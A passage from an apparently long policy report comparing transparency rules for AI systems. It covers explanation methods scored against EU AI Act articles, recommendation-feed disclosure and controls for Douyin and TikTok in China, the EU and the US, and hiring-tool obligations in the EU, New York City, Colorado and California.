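| Article 86: explaining a decision to the person affected | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |
| Articles 13–14: instructions and human oversight | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | Partial dependence plots, 0.65 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV: technical documentation | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | Partial dependence plots, 0.70 |

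Anchors finds a short if-then rule that is usually enough to produce the same result, while RuleSHAP uses Shapley values to help build a set of rules. DiCE, which searches for counterfactuals, has a published score of 0.67 for Article 86, the same as RuleSHAP, while LIME scores 0.40.

LIME's low score fits the experimental evidence, but SHAP's lead over counterfactuals is less convincing. Sovrano and colleagues found that changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 didn't alter the rankings, but they didn't test whether errors in the methods' own scores would, although those scores involve at least as much judgement. A single score for SHAP also can't capture the effect of the comparison group, which changed the main reason even on the simple scorecard.

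DiCE scores poorly on stability because running it again can produce a different counterfactual. This is a problem if a lender can keep rerunning it until it finds one that avoids an awkward factor. But anyone with access to the model can check any counterfactual it produces by making the stated change and rerunning the application.

Sovrano and colleagues stress that a high score doesn't prove compliance. They suggest using SHAP to provide the evidence, then counterfactuals or simple rules to present it to people who need something easier to read. The lender could keep the Shapley values and details of the comparison group in its technical file, and put the sentence about card utilisation in the letter to the refused applicant.

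## A recommendation feed: Douyin in China, TikTok in Europe and the United States

The Chinese technology company ByteDance built two short-video apps with similar feeds, Douyin for mainland China and TikTok for other countries. Both choose the next video using signals such as how long the viewer watched the last one. A lender can explain its decision about an applicant in a letter, but few viewers would read an explanation for each of the hundreds of small decisions a feed makes about them every day. China and the EU therefore require a general description of the system and a way to turn off personalisation. In TikTok's case, the United States has been more concerned with who controls the algorithm.

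### China's recommendation provisions

China's main rules for feeds, the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022), took effect on 1 March 2022. Under Article 16, a company must clearly tell users about its recommendation algorithm and publish the algorithm's basic principles, purposes and main operating mechanisms. Under Article 17, it must offer either an option that doesn't target the user's individual characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. It must also let users choose or delete the tags it uses to target them, such as "likes cooking".

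The provisions require a company to explain a particular result only when its algorithm has a major influence on someone's rights and interests. This resembles a refused borrower's right under the Personal Information Protection Law. A courier whose app cuts their pay might qualify, but someone who sees too many cooking videos almost certainly would not. Article 12 only encourages companies to improve the explainability (可解释性) of how they rank and display content.

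Unless another law sets a different penalty, a company that breaks Article 16 or 17 can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, but only if it refuses to correct the problem or the circumstances are serious. Even the maximum is one five-hundredth of the top fixed fine under the Personal Information Protection Law. The authorities can also suspend updates to the service, which would cost a video feed far more than the fine.

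### What a company files, and what the public sees

The provisions also introduced algorithm filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file within ten working days of launch. The company submits details of the service and the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it intends to publish. If the documents are complete, the authorities issue a filing number within 30 working days. The company must display the number in its app, with a link to the public entry.

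Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, examined the first 30 public entries and the registry's user manual. Most entries were a single page with six short answers. The social media site Weibo, for example, described its list of trending searches roughly like this:

popularity = (searches + discussion + sharing) × interaction rate coefficient

Sheehan and Du point out that an outsider could almost have guessed the formula. It doesn't show how Weibo measures discussion or sets the coefficient, so nobody could use it to check why a topic reached the top of the list.

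The regulator receives more. Screenshots in the manual show that a company must name each dataset it used to train the algorithm, give its source, and state whether the inputs include biometric or other personal information. The company also uploads a security self-assessment, which the public can't see. Other pages of the form have titles such as "Algorithm Strategy", but the manual doesn't show their contents. Sheehan and Du found no sign that companies have to hand over the algorithm or its code.

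Officials may also struggle to use the information they get. Sheehan and Du cite a report that ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms at a meeting with the regulator. The provisions let the authorities inspect an algorithm and demand technical help, but anyone who takes part must keep trade secrets confidential.

Sheehan and Du compare the filings with model cards, short documents in which developers report how well a model performs, often for different groups of people. Outsiders can use a model card to look for bias. The Chinese filing emphasises security, and the government decides what counts as a risk. (The registry has since expanded to generative AI, where scholars quoted in ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* disagree about whether it works as a register or a licence.)

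### The 2024–25 campaign

From November 2024 to 14 February 2025, the Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies ran a campaign against what they considered typical problems with platform algorithms. Its targets included manipulated ranking lists, violations of gig workers' rights and prices that vary with a customer's characteristics, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced CAC special action of clear and bright governance*.

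Another target was the "information cocoon", a feed that shows the viewer little beyond the same kind of content. Cai Ming, of the Chinese law firm Guantao, describes the campaign's checklist in *"清朗行动"视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考* (roughly, "algorithm compliance from the perspective of the campaign"). For cocoons, companies had to review how users choose their interests, how the company manages user tags, whether its anti-addiction measures work, and how it protects personal information. An engineer can turn the first two items into menus fairly directly.

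In January 2025, while the campaign was still running, Douyin promised ten transparency measures (Global Times, *Douyin to launch safety & trust center to boost algorithm transparency*, 2025). It then opened a website about its algorithm. According to Feng's *ByteDance-owned Douyin sheds light on recommendation algorithm amid regulatory pressure*, Douyin describes the algorithm there as a mathematical model that links users' behaviour to features of the content without understanding the content itself. The signals include likes, follows, shares and viewing time. Douyin also denies on the site that the app spies on its users.

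That April, Douyin engineer Liu Chang said that the app hardly relies on labels, although many people assume it works by matching labels on videos with labels on users. Instead, neural networks predict how likely each user is to take actions such as finishing or liking a video, and the app shows the videos with the highest predictions. Wang Xiaowei (2025) reported Liu's account in the newspaper *Securities Times*, in *平台算法从"黑箱"走向透明* ("platform algorithms move from black box to transparency").

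If Liu is right, part of Article 17 may have little effect on Douyin. A user who deletes the tag "likes cooking" could still get cooking videos, because the networks learn from the user's viewing history. Douyin could build the menu that the law requires without giving users much control over the feed. The option to turn off personalisation doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't depend on tags.

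Liu's account also leaves out how much each action counts. Suppose a feed ranks videos by this score:

score = chance of finishing + *w* × chance of liking

A feed might score each video by adding the chance that a viewer finishes it to *w* times the chance that the viewer likes it. A viewer has a 60 per cent chance of finishing video A and a 2 per cent chance of liking it. For video B, the chances are 40 and 10 per cent. If *w* is 1, A scores 0.62 and B scores 0.50, so A comes first. If *w* is 5, A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.90, so B comes first. The order changes when *w* passes 2.5. A company could truthfully publish that it considers both finishing and liking, and users still wouldn't know which of the two decides what they see.

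In March 2026 Douyin added an interactive demonstration. Visitors can watch the system match an imaginary user with videos, change the time of day, and move a slider that adds random variation to the recommendations. Douyin's transparency site had received more than two million visits in under a year, according to Huanqiu (2026), a Chinese news site whose article *抖音上线"算法体验"小程序* reads much like a company announcement. Feng puts Douyin's daily audience at more than 600 million people, so the site received about one visit for every 300 daily users. The demonstration can teach visitors how such a system works, but it doesn't explain their own feeds.

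Delivery platforms wrote their disclosures for couriers. Meituan, a large food delivery company, announced eight measures, including steps to reduce fatigue and publishing how it allocates orders. It said the aim was to give couriers orders along the same route, so that they earn more while riding safely and customers get their food on time. It also planned to phase out deductions for late deliveries by the end of 2025. This information is more useful to couriers than a general account of the algorithm, because it concerns how they get work and pay.

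Wang Xiaowei also reports criticism that some platforms used the disclosures as publicity. They announced improvements without explaining the core rules, or declared their algorithms ethical without any outside check.

After the campaign, on 22 May 2025, the Cyberspace Administration announced its findings and further measures, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced measures following special action*. By then Douyin had introduced a feature for evaluating content preferences, as Dou reported in *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms* (2025). That August, Beijing's internet regulator ordered major platforms to publish the rationale, objectives and operating mechanisms of their algorithms, and displayed the results on its official WeChat account. MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules*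 (2025) reports that Douyin was in the first batch. Article 16 had required almost exactly the same information since 2022, which suggests that the regulator found the earlier notices inadequate.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to TikTok since August 2023. Article 27 requires online platforms, except small ones, to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. They must explain in plain language which criteria matter most and why some matter more than others. If users can choose between versions of a feed, they must be able to get to that option directly and easily from the feed itself. The Chinese provisions require only that the option to switch off recommendations be "convenient".

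Article 38 applies only to very large platforms and search engines, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to assess things like someone's interests or behaviour. TikTok announced its version in August 2023. European users who turn off personalisation see videos popular in their area and around the world, and the feed of accounts they follow becomes chronological. Article 38 doesn't specify what should replace the personalised feed or require platforms to make the alternative the default.

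Neither article requires a platform to give a reason for each video. In December 2022, before the DSA's duties applied to it, TikTok announced a tool that would do so. In the announcement, quoted in Pixel Envy's *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them*, the company said it wanted to help people understand why it had recommended a particular video.

The tool's reasons were often wrong. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, ran automated TikTok accounts and compared the stated reasons with what the accounts had done. One account had never posted a comment, yet TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34 per cent of its recommended videos. Every explanation also included generic reasons, such as the video's popularity in the user's country. Unlike the teams that tested credit models,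 these researchers could rule out a stated reason by checking the account's history. An American lender that sent a false reason like this would break Regulation B, but Article 27 sets no comparable test for individual recommendations.

The DSA also gives specialists access that ordinary users don't have. Under Article 37, very large platforms must pay for an independent audit of their duties under Articles 27 and 38 at least once a year and publish a report. Article 40 lets regulators demand an explanation of how a recommender system works and how the company tested it. Approved researchers can apply for internal data to study risks to society, and eligible researchers can use publicly available data. In China, by contrast, a company's confidential filing goes only to the authorities.

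### AliExpress's commitments

The European Commission's case against AliExpress, a shopping platform owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, shows in more detail what the Commission accepts as recommender transparency. The Commission opened the case in March 2024 (European Commission, *Commission opens formal proceedings against AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*, 2024). In June 2025 it accepted promises from AliExpress and made them binding for five years.

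*Commission makes AliExpress' commitments under the Digital Services Act binding* (European Commission, 2025) lists two commitments on recommendations. AliExpress must give all users, including those without an account, a user-friendly choice about personalisation for each of its recommender systems. It must also explain in plain language how it recommends products, in its terms, in its transparency centre and on the search results page. Shoppers are much more likely to see the explanation on the results page than in the terms.

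AliExpress promised more detail about advertisements than about ordinary recommendations, which get only the general explanation. A shopper who clicks on the "Ad" label will see the main targeting criteria, the advertiser and who paid for the ad.

Chapman (2025), in *Lessons From AliExpress' Binding Commitments Under EU's Digital Services Act*, argues that the promises are too vague, because a "user-friendly option" is not a measurable goal and a plain-language description is less useful than a list of all the input data and their weights. The earlier example of finishing and liking a video supports the point about weights. But a seller who knew the exact weights could use them to push poor products up the rankings. Giving the weights only to auditors and researchers would reduce this risk, though shoppers would then have to rely on those specialists.

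The commitments do help researchers, because AliExpress must let eligible researchers collect public data automatically, download it through a dedicated interface and request customised datasets. Chapman notes that Article 40 doesn't specify these methods. An independent trustee reports to the Commission on whether AliExpress is meeting its commitments, and any breach of them automatically counts as a breach of the DSA.

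In July 2026 the European Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for failing to assess and reduce the risk of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products (*Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026), not for failing to explain its recommendations. The Law Society of Ireland's *AliExpress handed €550 million DSA fine* adds that the flaws in the company's risk assessment concerned, among other things, the impact of its recommender systems. A platform therefore has to study the effects of its recommendations as well as describe how it makes them.

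### The American joint venture

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance gave up control of it. Supporters feared that the Chinese government could obtain Americans' data or influence what they saw. The law didn't require TikTok to explain its recommendations to users.

ByteDance completed a deal in January 2026 that transferred parts of the American business to a new joint venture. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent of the venture, and affiliates of its existing investors received 30.1 per cent, according to a memo that Fortune (2025) described the month before. Most of the venture's seven board members are American. According to Fortune (2026), the arrangement looks much like one ByteDance had proposed years earlier.

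The venture reviews the app's code, sets content moderation policies and retrains the recommendation algorithm on American users' data. The investment firm Silver Lake, one of the largest new shareholders, announced that the algorithm would stay in Oracle's American cloud. Outside experts audit the venture's privacy and cybersecurity programme. TikTok's global business still runs advertising, marketing and online shopping in the United States, according to Retail TouchPoints.

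Keeping the algorithm on Oracle's servers makes it harder for an outsider to change it secretly, and retraining changes the examples it learns from, but neither measure shows a viewer why a particular video appeared. Code review is a limited check for manipulation, because the feed's choices depend mostly on numbers the model learned in training. A reviewer would also have to run the system and see which videos it favours. The announcement promises that the venture will test the algorithm, but not that it will report the results to users.

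The five questions from the start of the report show how far the three approaches differ:

| | China: recommendation provisions | EU: Digital Services Act | United States: joint venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Users and the public; the regulator receives a fuller file | Users, auditors, regulators and researchers | Mainly the venture's own reviewers and security auditors |
| Subject | The algorithm's principles and mechanisms; individual results only if they have a major effect | The main parameters of each recommender system, and its risks | The code, the training data and who has access |
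| Timing | A filing within ten working days of launch, updated after changes | A standing description; audits at least once a year | Continuing review, retraining and testing |
| Form | A notice, a filing, tag controls and an off switch | Terms and conditions, a feed without profiling, and audit reports | Code review, secure hosting and security certificates |
| Checker | The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Independent auditors and regulators | The venture and outside cybersecurity experts |

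### Whether users find the controls, and whether they work

Douyin added a switch for personalised recommendations after the provisions, but many users may not know where it is. Wei and Yan (2023) surveyed 309 Douyin users in a rural part of Guangxi, in southern China, for *Measuring Users' Awareness of Content Recommendation Algorithm*. Half thought they knew how to turn off personalised videos, but interviews suggested that some were guessing. One man who had answered yes said only that such buttons were normally in the settings. Reaching the switch took at least four steps, which some users thought was too much trouble.

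A third of the users chose to turn off personalised videos, and two thirds chose to turn off personalised ads. The questionnaire had shown people the steps if they didn't know them, so these figures probably overstate how many would turn them off unprompted. The researchers also recruited people through social media contacts, and the sample doesn't represent Douyin users in general.

Survey respondents who were more aware that Douyin personalises content were more likely to keep personalisation on, while those more concerned about privacy and bias were more likely to turn it off. Better explanations might therefore leave many people's settings unchanged, though a survey can't show how people would respond if they understood the feed better.

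There is stronger evidence that the switch affects how people use the app. In a field experiment reported in *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), researchers paid some Douyin users to turn off personalisation for four weeks and others to stop using the app. Afterwards, the first group used Douyin significantly less than a control group and reported working or studying more efficiently. The second group's use did not change significantly. The lower use among people who turned off personalisation gives Douyin a commercial reason not to make the switch too prominent.

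The researchers paid people to turn off personalisation, so the experiment doesn't show how many would do it by choice. *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin's Personalized Recommendation Algorithm* (Gao, Lyu and Meng, 2025) is a registered trial of whether information about the benefits would persuade 1,200 users to turn it off. Gao, Lyu and Meng planned to check people's settings from screenshots, which would be more reliable than survey answers, but they have posted no results on the trial registry.

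TikTok users who want to keep a personalised feed but see less of one topic can mark a video "Not Interested". In *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), Kaplan, Patel and colleagues tested this button on the mobile app with automated accounts. They first made accounts appear interested in one topic by searching for it, watching 25 of the results, then watching every video on that topic among the next 200 in the feed. They copied each account's viewing history to new accounts to compare different responses from the same starting point.

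In a first test, accounts that kept watching cooking videos got a feed in which 30.5 per cent of the videos were about cooking. The share was 16 per cent for accounts that skipped them and 4.75 per cent for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". The 4.75 per cent share was not significantly different from that for an account with no known interests. The "Not Interested" button therefore worked well, but users have to open the "Share" menu or press and hold the video to find it.

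The researchers then ran five experiments on each of three topics. "Not Interested" reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did in 10 of the 15 experiments. After 200 videos, some accounts stopped rejecting the topic and began watching it again. The last two columns show how often these accounts then received significantly more videos on the topic than accounts that kept rejecting it.

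| Topic | Share of feed after initial training | Share for an untrained account | Topic returned after skipping | Topic returned after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

For cooking, this may be what the user wants, because someone who starts watching recipes again is probably interested in them again. It is more worrying for someone who is trying to stop gambling and watches a few betting videos in a weak moment. Real users also like, share and comment, and few would reject a topic as consistently as a program does, so the button may work less well for them. Kaplan and colleagues did not test the non-profiled feed that Article 38 requires. In principle, that feed should better protect someone trying to stop gambling, because it ignores viewing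 history and so can't respond to a relapse, but it could still show betting videos that are popular with other users.

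## A hiring tool: instructions, audits and notices in Europe and the United States

Suppose a company sells software that reads résumés and scores each applicant from 0 to 100, and employers interview the applicants with the highest scores. The main document that transparency law requires for this software varies by jurisdiction, even though the product is the same.

| | EU: AI Act | New York City: Local Law 144 | Colorado: 2026 law | California: privacy rules |
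|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main document | Instructions for use | A bias audit with statistics by sex and race | A notice after a rejection | A notice before use, and more detail on request |
| Addressee | The employer | The public | The rejected applicant | The applicant |
| Start | 2 December 2027 | Enforced since July 2023 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Checker | The vendor itself, then national authorities | An independent auditor and a city agency | The state attorney general | The state privacy agency and attorney general |

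### The European manual

The AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. A vendor can sometimes avoid that label by showing that its system poses no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people, as a résumé scorer does.

Article 13 requires the vendor to make a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent" for the employer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The vendor must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances in which it may go wrong. The instructions must also include, "where applicable", the technical features that help explain the output and the information employers need to interpret it, according to Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*.

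For the résumé product, the manual might explain that a score of 70 means the applicant ranks above 70 per cent of past applicants for similar jobs, not that they have a 70 per cent chance of doing the job well. It might also warn recruiters that a three-point gap means nothing, or that the model handles career breaks badly. A recruiter could use this information without knowing why a particular applicant scored 58.

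It is unclear whether that would be enough. A vendor with no explanation software could argue that the words "where applicable" excuse it from explaining scores. An authority could reply that nobody can properly interpret a score of 58 without some idea of what produced it. Article 13 doesn't name a method, so the vendor has to take a position before it builds the product.

Articles 11 and 14 affect the same design. Article 11 requires the vendor to write technical documentation before the sale and keep it for the authorities. The documentation describes the system's logic, main design choices, data and test results. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, interpret its output correctly and override it.

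If the vendor adds a panel showing which parts of a résumé raised or lowered the score, it has to explain in the manual how recruiters should read the panel and record in the technical file how the software calculates what the panel shows. Recruiters also need a way to act on what they see, such as a button that moves an applicant up the list and records the reason.

The vendor of a hiring system carries out the conformity assessment itself. It checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. Outside bodies assess only some other products, chiefly certain biometric systems. National authorities can demand the technical documentation later, but no independent reviewer has to read the manual before an employer relies on it.

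Applicants get much less from these three articles. Elsewhere, the Act requires employers to tell applicants that they are using such a system, and Article 86 may give a rejected applicant the right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision.

All these duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Twenty-five days before that, the EU adopted an amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems like the résumé product, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as toys.

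### The unfinished standards

The delay gives the standards committee time to catch up. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce AI standards by April 2025, and it later extended the deadline to August 2026. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts, and national standards bodies then comment and vote on them.

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes how a draft standard turns a legal clause into work for an engineer. The draft's verbs have fixed meanings, with "shall" marking a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. An annex matches each requirement to the legal provision it supports, and consultants appointed by the Commission check the match. If the Official Journal then cites the standard, a vendor that follows it is presumed to comply and no longer has to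 justify each part of its own approach. An authority that thinks the vendor's manual is inadequate has to rebut that presumption.

The committee has changed its mind about where transparency belongs. It first planned a single document on logging, transparency and human oversight, according to the Serbian standards body ISS. In March 2026 ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) listed transparency together with human oversight. The committee now has three separate drafts:

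| Draft | Subject | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Sent to national bodies for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In development, with a published scope |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | German public comment period ended on 7 October 2026 |

The first and third entries come from CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the transparency draft is meant to cover terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations that put AI systems on the market. The draft isn't specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to define what a recruiter needs to know about a score of 58.

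Bisconti and Galisai think general standards have to leave such questions open. A general standard can require a vendor to measure and document errors, but an error rate that is tolerable in one industry may be unacceptable in another. They want additional standards to set the targets for particular uses. For transparency, they suggest that standards specify the fields in the technical documentation, a short public summary of each system's uses and limits, and screens on which users can inspect the main variables behind an output, override it and record their decision.

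They don't expect vendors to explain the model's internal calculations. They write that for many AI systems, no such explanation would count as engineering proof of safety, so the evidence has to come from tests, statistics and a structured argument linking both to the vendor's claims. StandICT.eu lists Bisconti among the people working on the transparency draft, so this is an insider's case for standards, but it also suggests what the finished text might contain.

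A vendor that wants to start now can use EN ISO/IEC 12792, which Europe adopted in 2025. It is a vocabulary for describing AI systems and doesn't prescribe steps, according to iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025). The committee has also published EN 18286, a quality management standard written for the AI Act. The Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité counts 18 published documents from the committee and 35 in development, but publication alone doesn't give a vendor a presumption of conformity.

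Outsiders can't easily follow the committee's work. The European Ombudsman has questioned the Commission about how open the process is. The Commission says that participants can see the minutes of the committee's meetings, but that data protection and copyright prevent it from sharing them with the public. Applicants therefore have trouble finding out how the committee decides what counts as transparent.

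### Explanation Cards

A vendor's explanation panel may still mislead recruiters. Günther and colleagues propose that every explanation come with an Explanation Card, a short text or chart that states what the reader can and can't conclude from the explanation. They made sample cards for a loan applicant and for a doctor assessing heart disease, but the idea also applies to hiring.

Suppose the pass mark is 70 and the vendor's software finds that a project management certificate would have raised an applicant's score from 58 to 72. The applicant will probably assume that this advice will still hold in a year, when they are older and have changed jobs. They may also assume that a higher-level certificate would work at least as well, and that the same advice suits people with similar résumés. With a complex model, all of these assumptions can be false even though the software's finding is true.

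To check the first assumption, the vendor looks for a range around the improved résumé in which the applicant always passes:

f(x) ≥ t for every x with l < x < u

Here f is the model's score, t is the pass mark, and l and u are the lower and upper limits for each input. If experience can vary from two to six years without changing the result, the card can guarantee that the certificate will be enough within that range. The researchers' loan card includes advice to save 100 Deutschmarks (the data are old) and a note that this works only if the applicant doesn't open a checking account.

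Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual gives no reliable information about the model's behaviour if it has no such range and also fails for similar applicants. One that passes either test is informative, but the range may be tiny, so the card has to give the range's size.

Their second card deals with SHAP, which Sovrano and colleagues ranked first for Articles 13 and 14. A recruiter who sees that experience took six points off a score can't conclude that more experience would have helped, because changing one input can also change the SHAP values of the others. In one of the heart disease examples, the SHAP values for age were higher among older patients, yet the model's predicted risk for one patient fell when the researchers raised only that patient's age.

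For the résumé product, the vendor could take the 50 past applicants most similar to this one, vary each person's years of experience, and record the smallest and largest changes in score. The card would show this range so that the recruiter could tell whether to draw a conclusion about experience. That would be reasonable if two more years added three to five points for everyone, but not if the effect ranged from minus ten to plus ten.

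Giving this work to the vendor, which has access to the model, means the recruiter doesn't need to know the pitfalls of SHAP. Günther and colleagues argue that the cards could help vendors comply with Article 13 and give employers material for an explanation under Article 86. But they haven't yet tested whether the cards prevent misunderstandings, and they concede that the SHAP card is fairly technical. They designed the cards for data in columns, such as age and income. A product that feeds the whole résumé to a language model has no column for "years of experience" to vary, so the vendor would first have to decide what counts as a meaningful change to the text.

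### New York's statistic

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an employer that uses an automated tool to hire or promote people to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and to publish the results, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The employer must also tell candidates in advance that it uses the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool considers. The law doesn't require the employer to tell candidates why they were rejected.

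The central figure in the audit is the impact ratio. For a tool that scores people, the auditor first finds the median score of all applicants, then the share of each group that scored above it, which the city calls the scoring rate:

impact ratio = scoring rate of the group ÷ scoring rate of the highest-scoring group

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 of the men and 48 of the women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 0.48 ÷ 0.52, or 0.92. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, so 0.92 looks reassuring.

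But the employer interviews only the top 20, who might be 14 men and six women. A woman's chance of an interview is then 6 per cent and a man's 14 per cent, a ratio of 0.43. The employer could still publish 0.92, because the scoring formula depends only on which half of the list people are in. If the software itself picked the same 20 candidates, the city's rule would require selection rates instead, and the published ratio would be 0.43, even though the model, the scores and the interviews would be identical.

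Auditors must also calculate ratios for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, because separate ratios for each can hide disparities. Suppose 50 white men, 50 Black men, 50 white women and 50 Black women apply, and 30 of the white men, 20 of the Black men, 20 of the white women and 30 of the Black women score above the median. Men and women do equally well, as do Black and white applicants, so the ratios for sex and for race are both 1. But the combined ratio for Black men and for white women is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67.

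The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability. Applicants, journalists and lawyers can use it to spot a pattern that no individual letter would reveal, but a rejected applicant can't use it to find out whether the software misread their résumé.

### How many employers comply

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

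The other employers may not have broken the law, because each employer decides whether its tool is covered. Under the city's rule, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that has published nothing may have no tool, a tool it considers outside the law, or a tool it is hiding. Nearly all the ratios in the published audits were above 0.8. That might mean the tools are fair, but employers with worse results had a reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them.

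The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency in charge, did little to check whether employers were complying. The New York State Comptroller audited its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of employers, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had found one case of possible non-compliance among 32 companies. The Comptroller's team found 17 among the same companies and made 13 recommendations, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

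The agency had particular trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. A regulator that depends on published documents will mostly find mistakes by employers that publish such documents. To catch the rest, it would have to ask employers what software they use and how much weight they give it.

### Colorado's individual notice

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, but it never took effect. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The governor signed a replacement on 14 May, only weeks before the old law was due to start (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The 2024 law would have required employers to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, whereas the new one focuses on notices and individual rights.

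The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers technology that materially influences decisions about jobs, loans, housing and several other matters. The vendor must give the employer documentation on the tool's intended uses, training data and limitations, and instructions for human review. The employer must tell applicants about the tool and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, describe the tool's role in plain language. The applicant can then ask for the personal data, correct factual errors and request a human review, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

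The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026) go into much more detail. The employer would have to give the principal reasons for the rejection, and a reference to its internal standards would not be enough. It would also have to disclose any score that was among the reasons, identify the personal data behind that score, and disclose anything the tool inferred about the applicant. In one of the department's examples, a system infers an applicant's socioeconomic status from their employment history and where they live.

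The core of a letter under the draft might read:

> We have decided not to offer you the job. An automated system gave your résumé a score of 58 out of 100, based on your job titles, dates of employment and qualifications. We gave this score the same weight as the scores from the employees who interviewed you. The principal reasons were your résumé score and the system's inference, from your job titles, that you have not managed staff. You can ask us to correct factual errors in your data and to have a person reconsider the decision.

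This is more than an American lender has to tell a refused borrower, since it includes the data behind the reasons and the part people played. The employer can write it only if the vendor's product reports which factors mattered. The draft therefore advises vendors to include instructions, where appropriate, for identifying the main factors behind an output. A vendor that prepares a good European manual will already have much of this material but still has to choose a comparison group before it can rank the reasons.

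According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), an applicant can correct a wrong employment date but not the score, because the law excludes opinions, predictions and scores from the right to correct data. If the system overlooked a management job because of an unusual title, the applicant is better off using the human review.

The details could still change. The department circulated a revised draft on 6 October, and the law requires final rules by 1 January, when the duties begin (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). The US Chamber of Commerce objects that parts of the revised draft go beyond the law, and asks for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The attorney general has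 offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

Crenshaw has a point about timing, because a vendor can't add reliable reasons to a product in a few weeks. But until 2030, the law requires the attorney general to give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if a fix is possible. It also gives applicants no new right to sue.

### California, and the weight of the score

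California's rules start on the same day but apply to fewer companies and fewer uses of the product. They cover only businesses subject to the state's privacy law, such as those with annual revenue above roughly $28 million, and only technology that makes a significant decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

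Where the rules apply, applicants learn more before the decision than they would in Colorado. The notice must describe the kinds of personal information that affect the output, how the employer uses the output, and what happens to people who opt out. After the decision, applicants can ask for their own output, the parameters that produced it and how the employer used it. The employer must normally let applicants either opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the result. An employer can be exempt from this requirement if it uses the tool solely to assess ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Whether an applicant may refuse the tool can therefore depend on the vendor's evidence that it works.

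The employer's duties in the three American jurisdictions depend heavily on how much it relies on the score. The employer in the table is assumed to be large enough for California's rules to apply.

| How the employer uses the score | New York City | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software rejects everyone below 50, and nobody checks | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A trained recruiter reviews every résumé, but the score counts most | Covered | Covered | Probably not covered |
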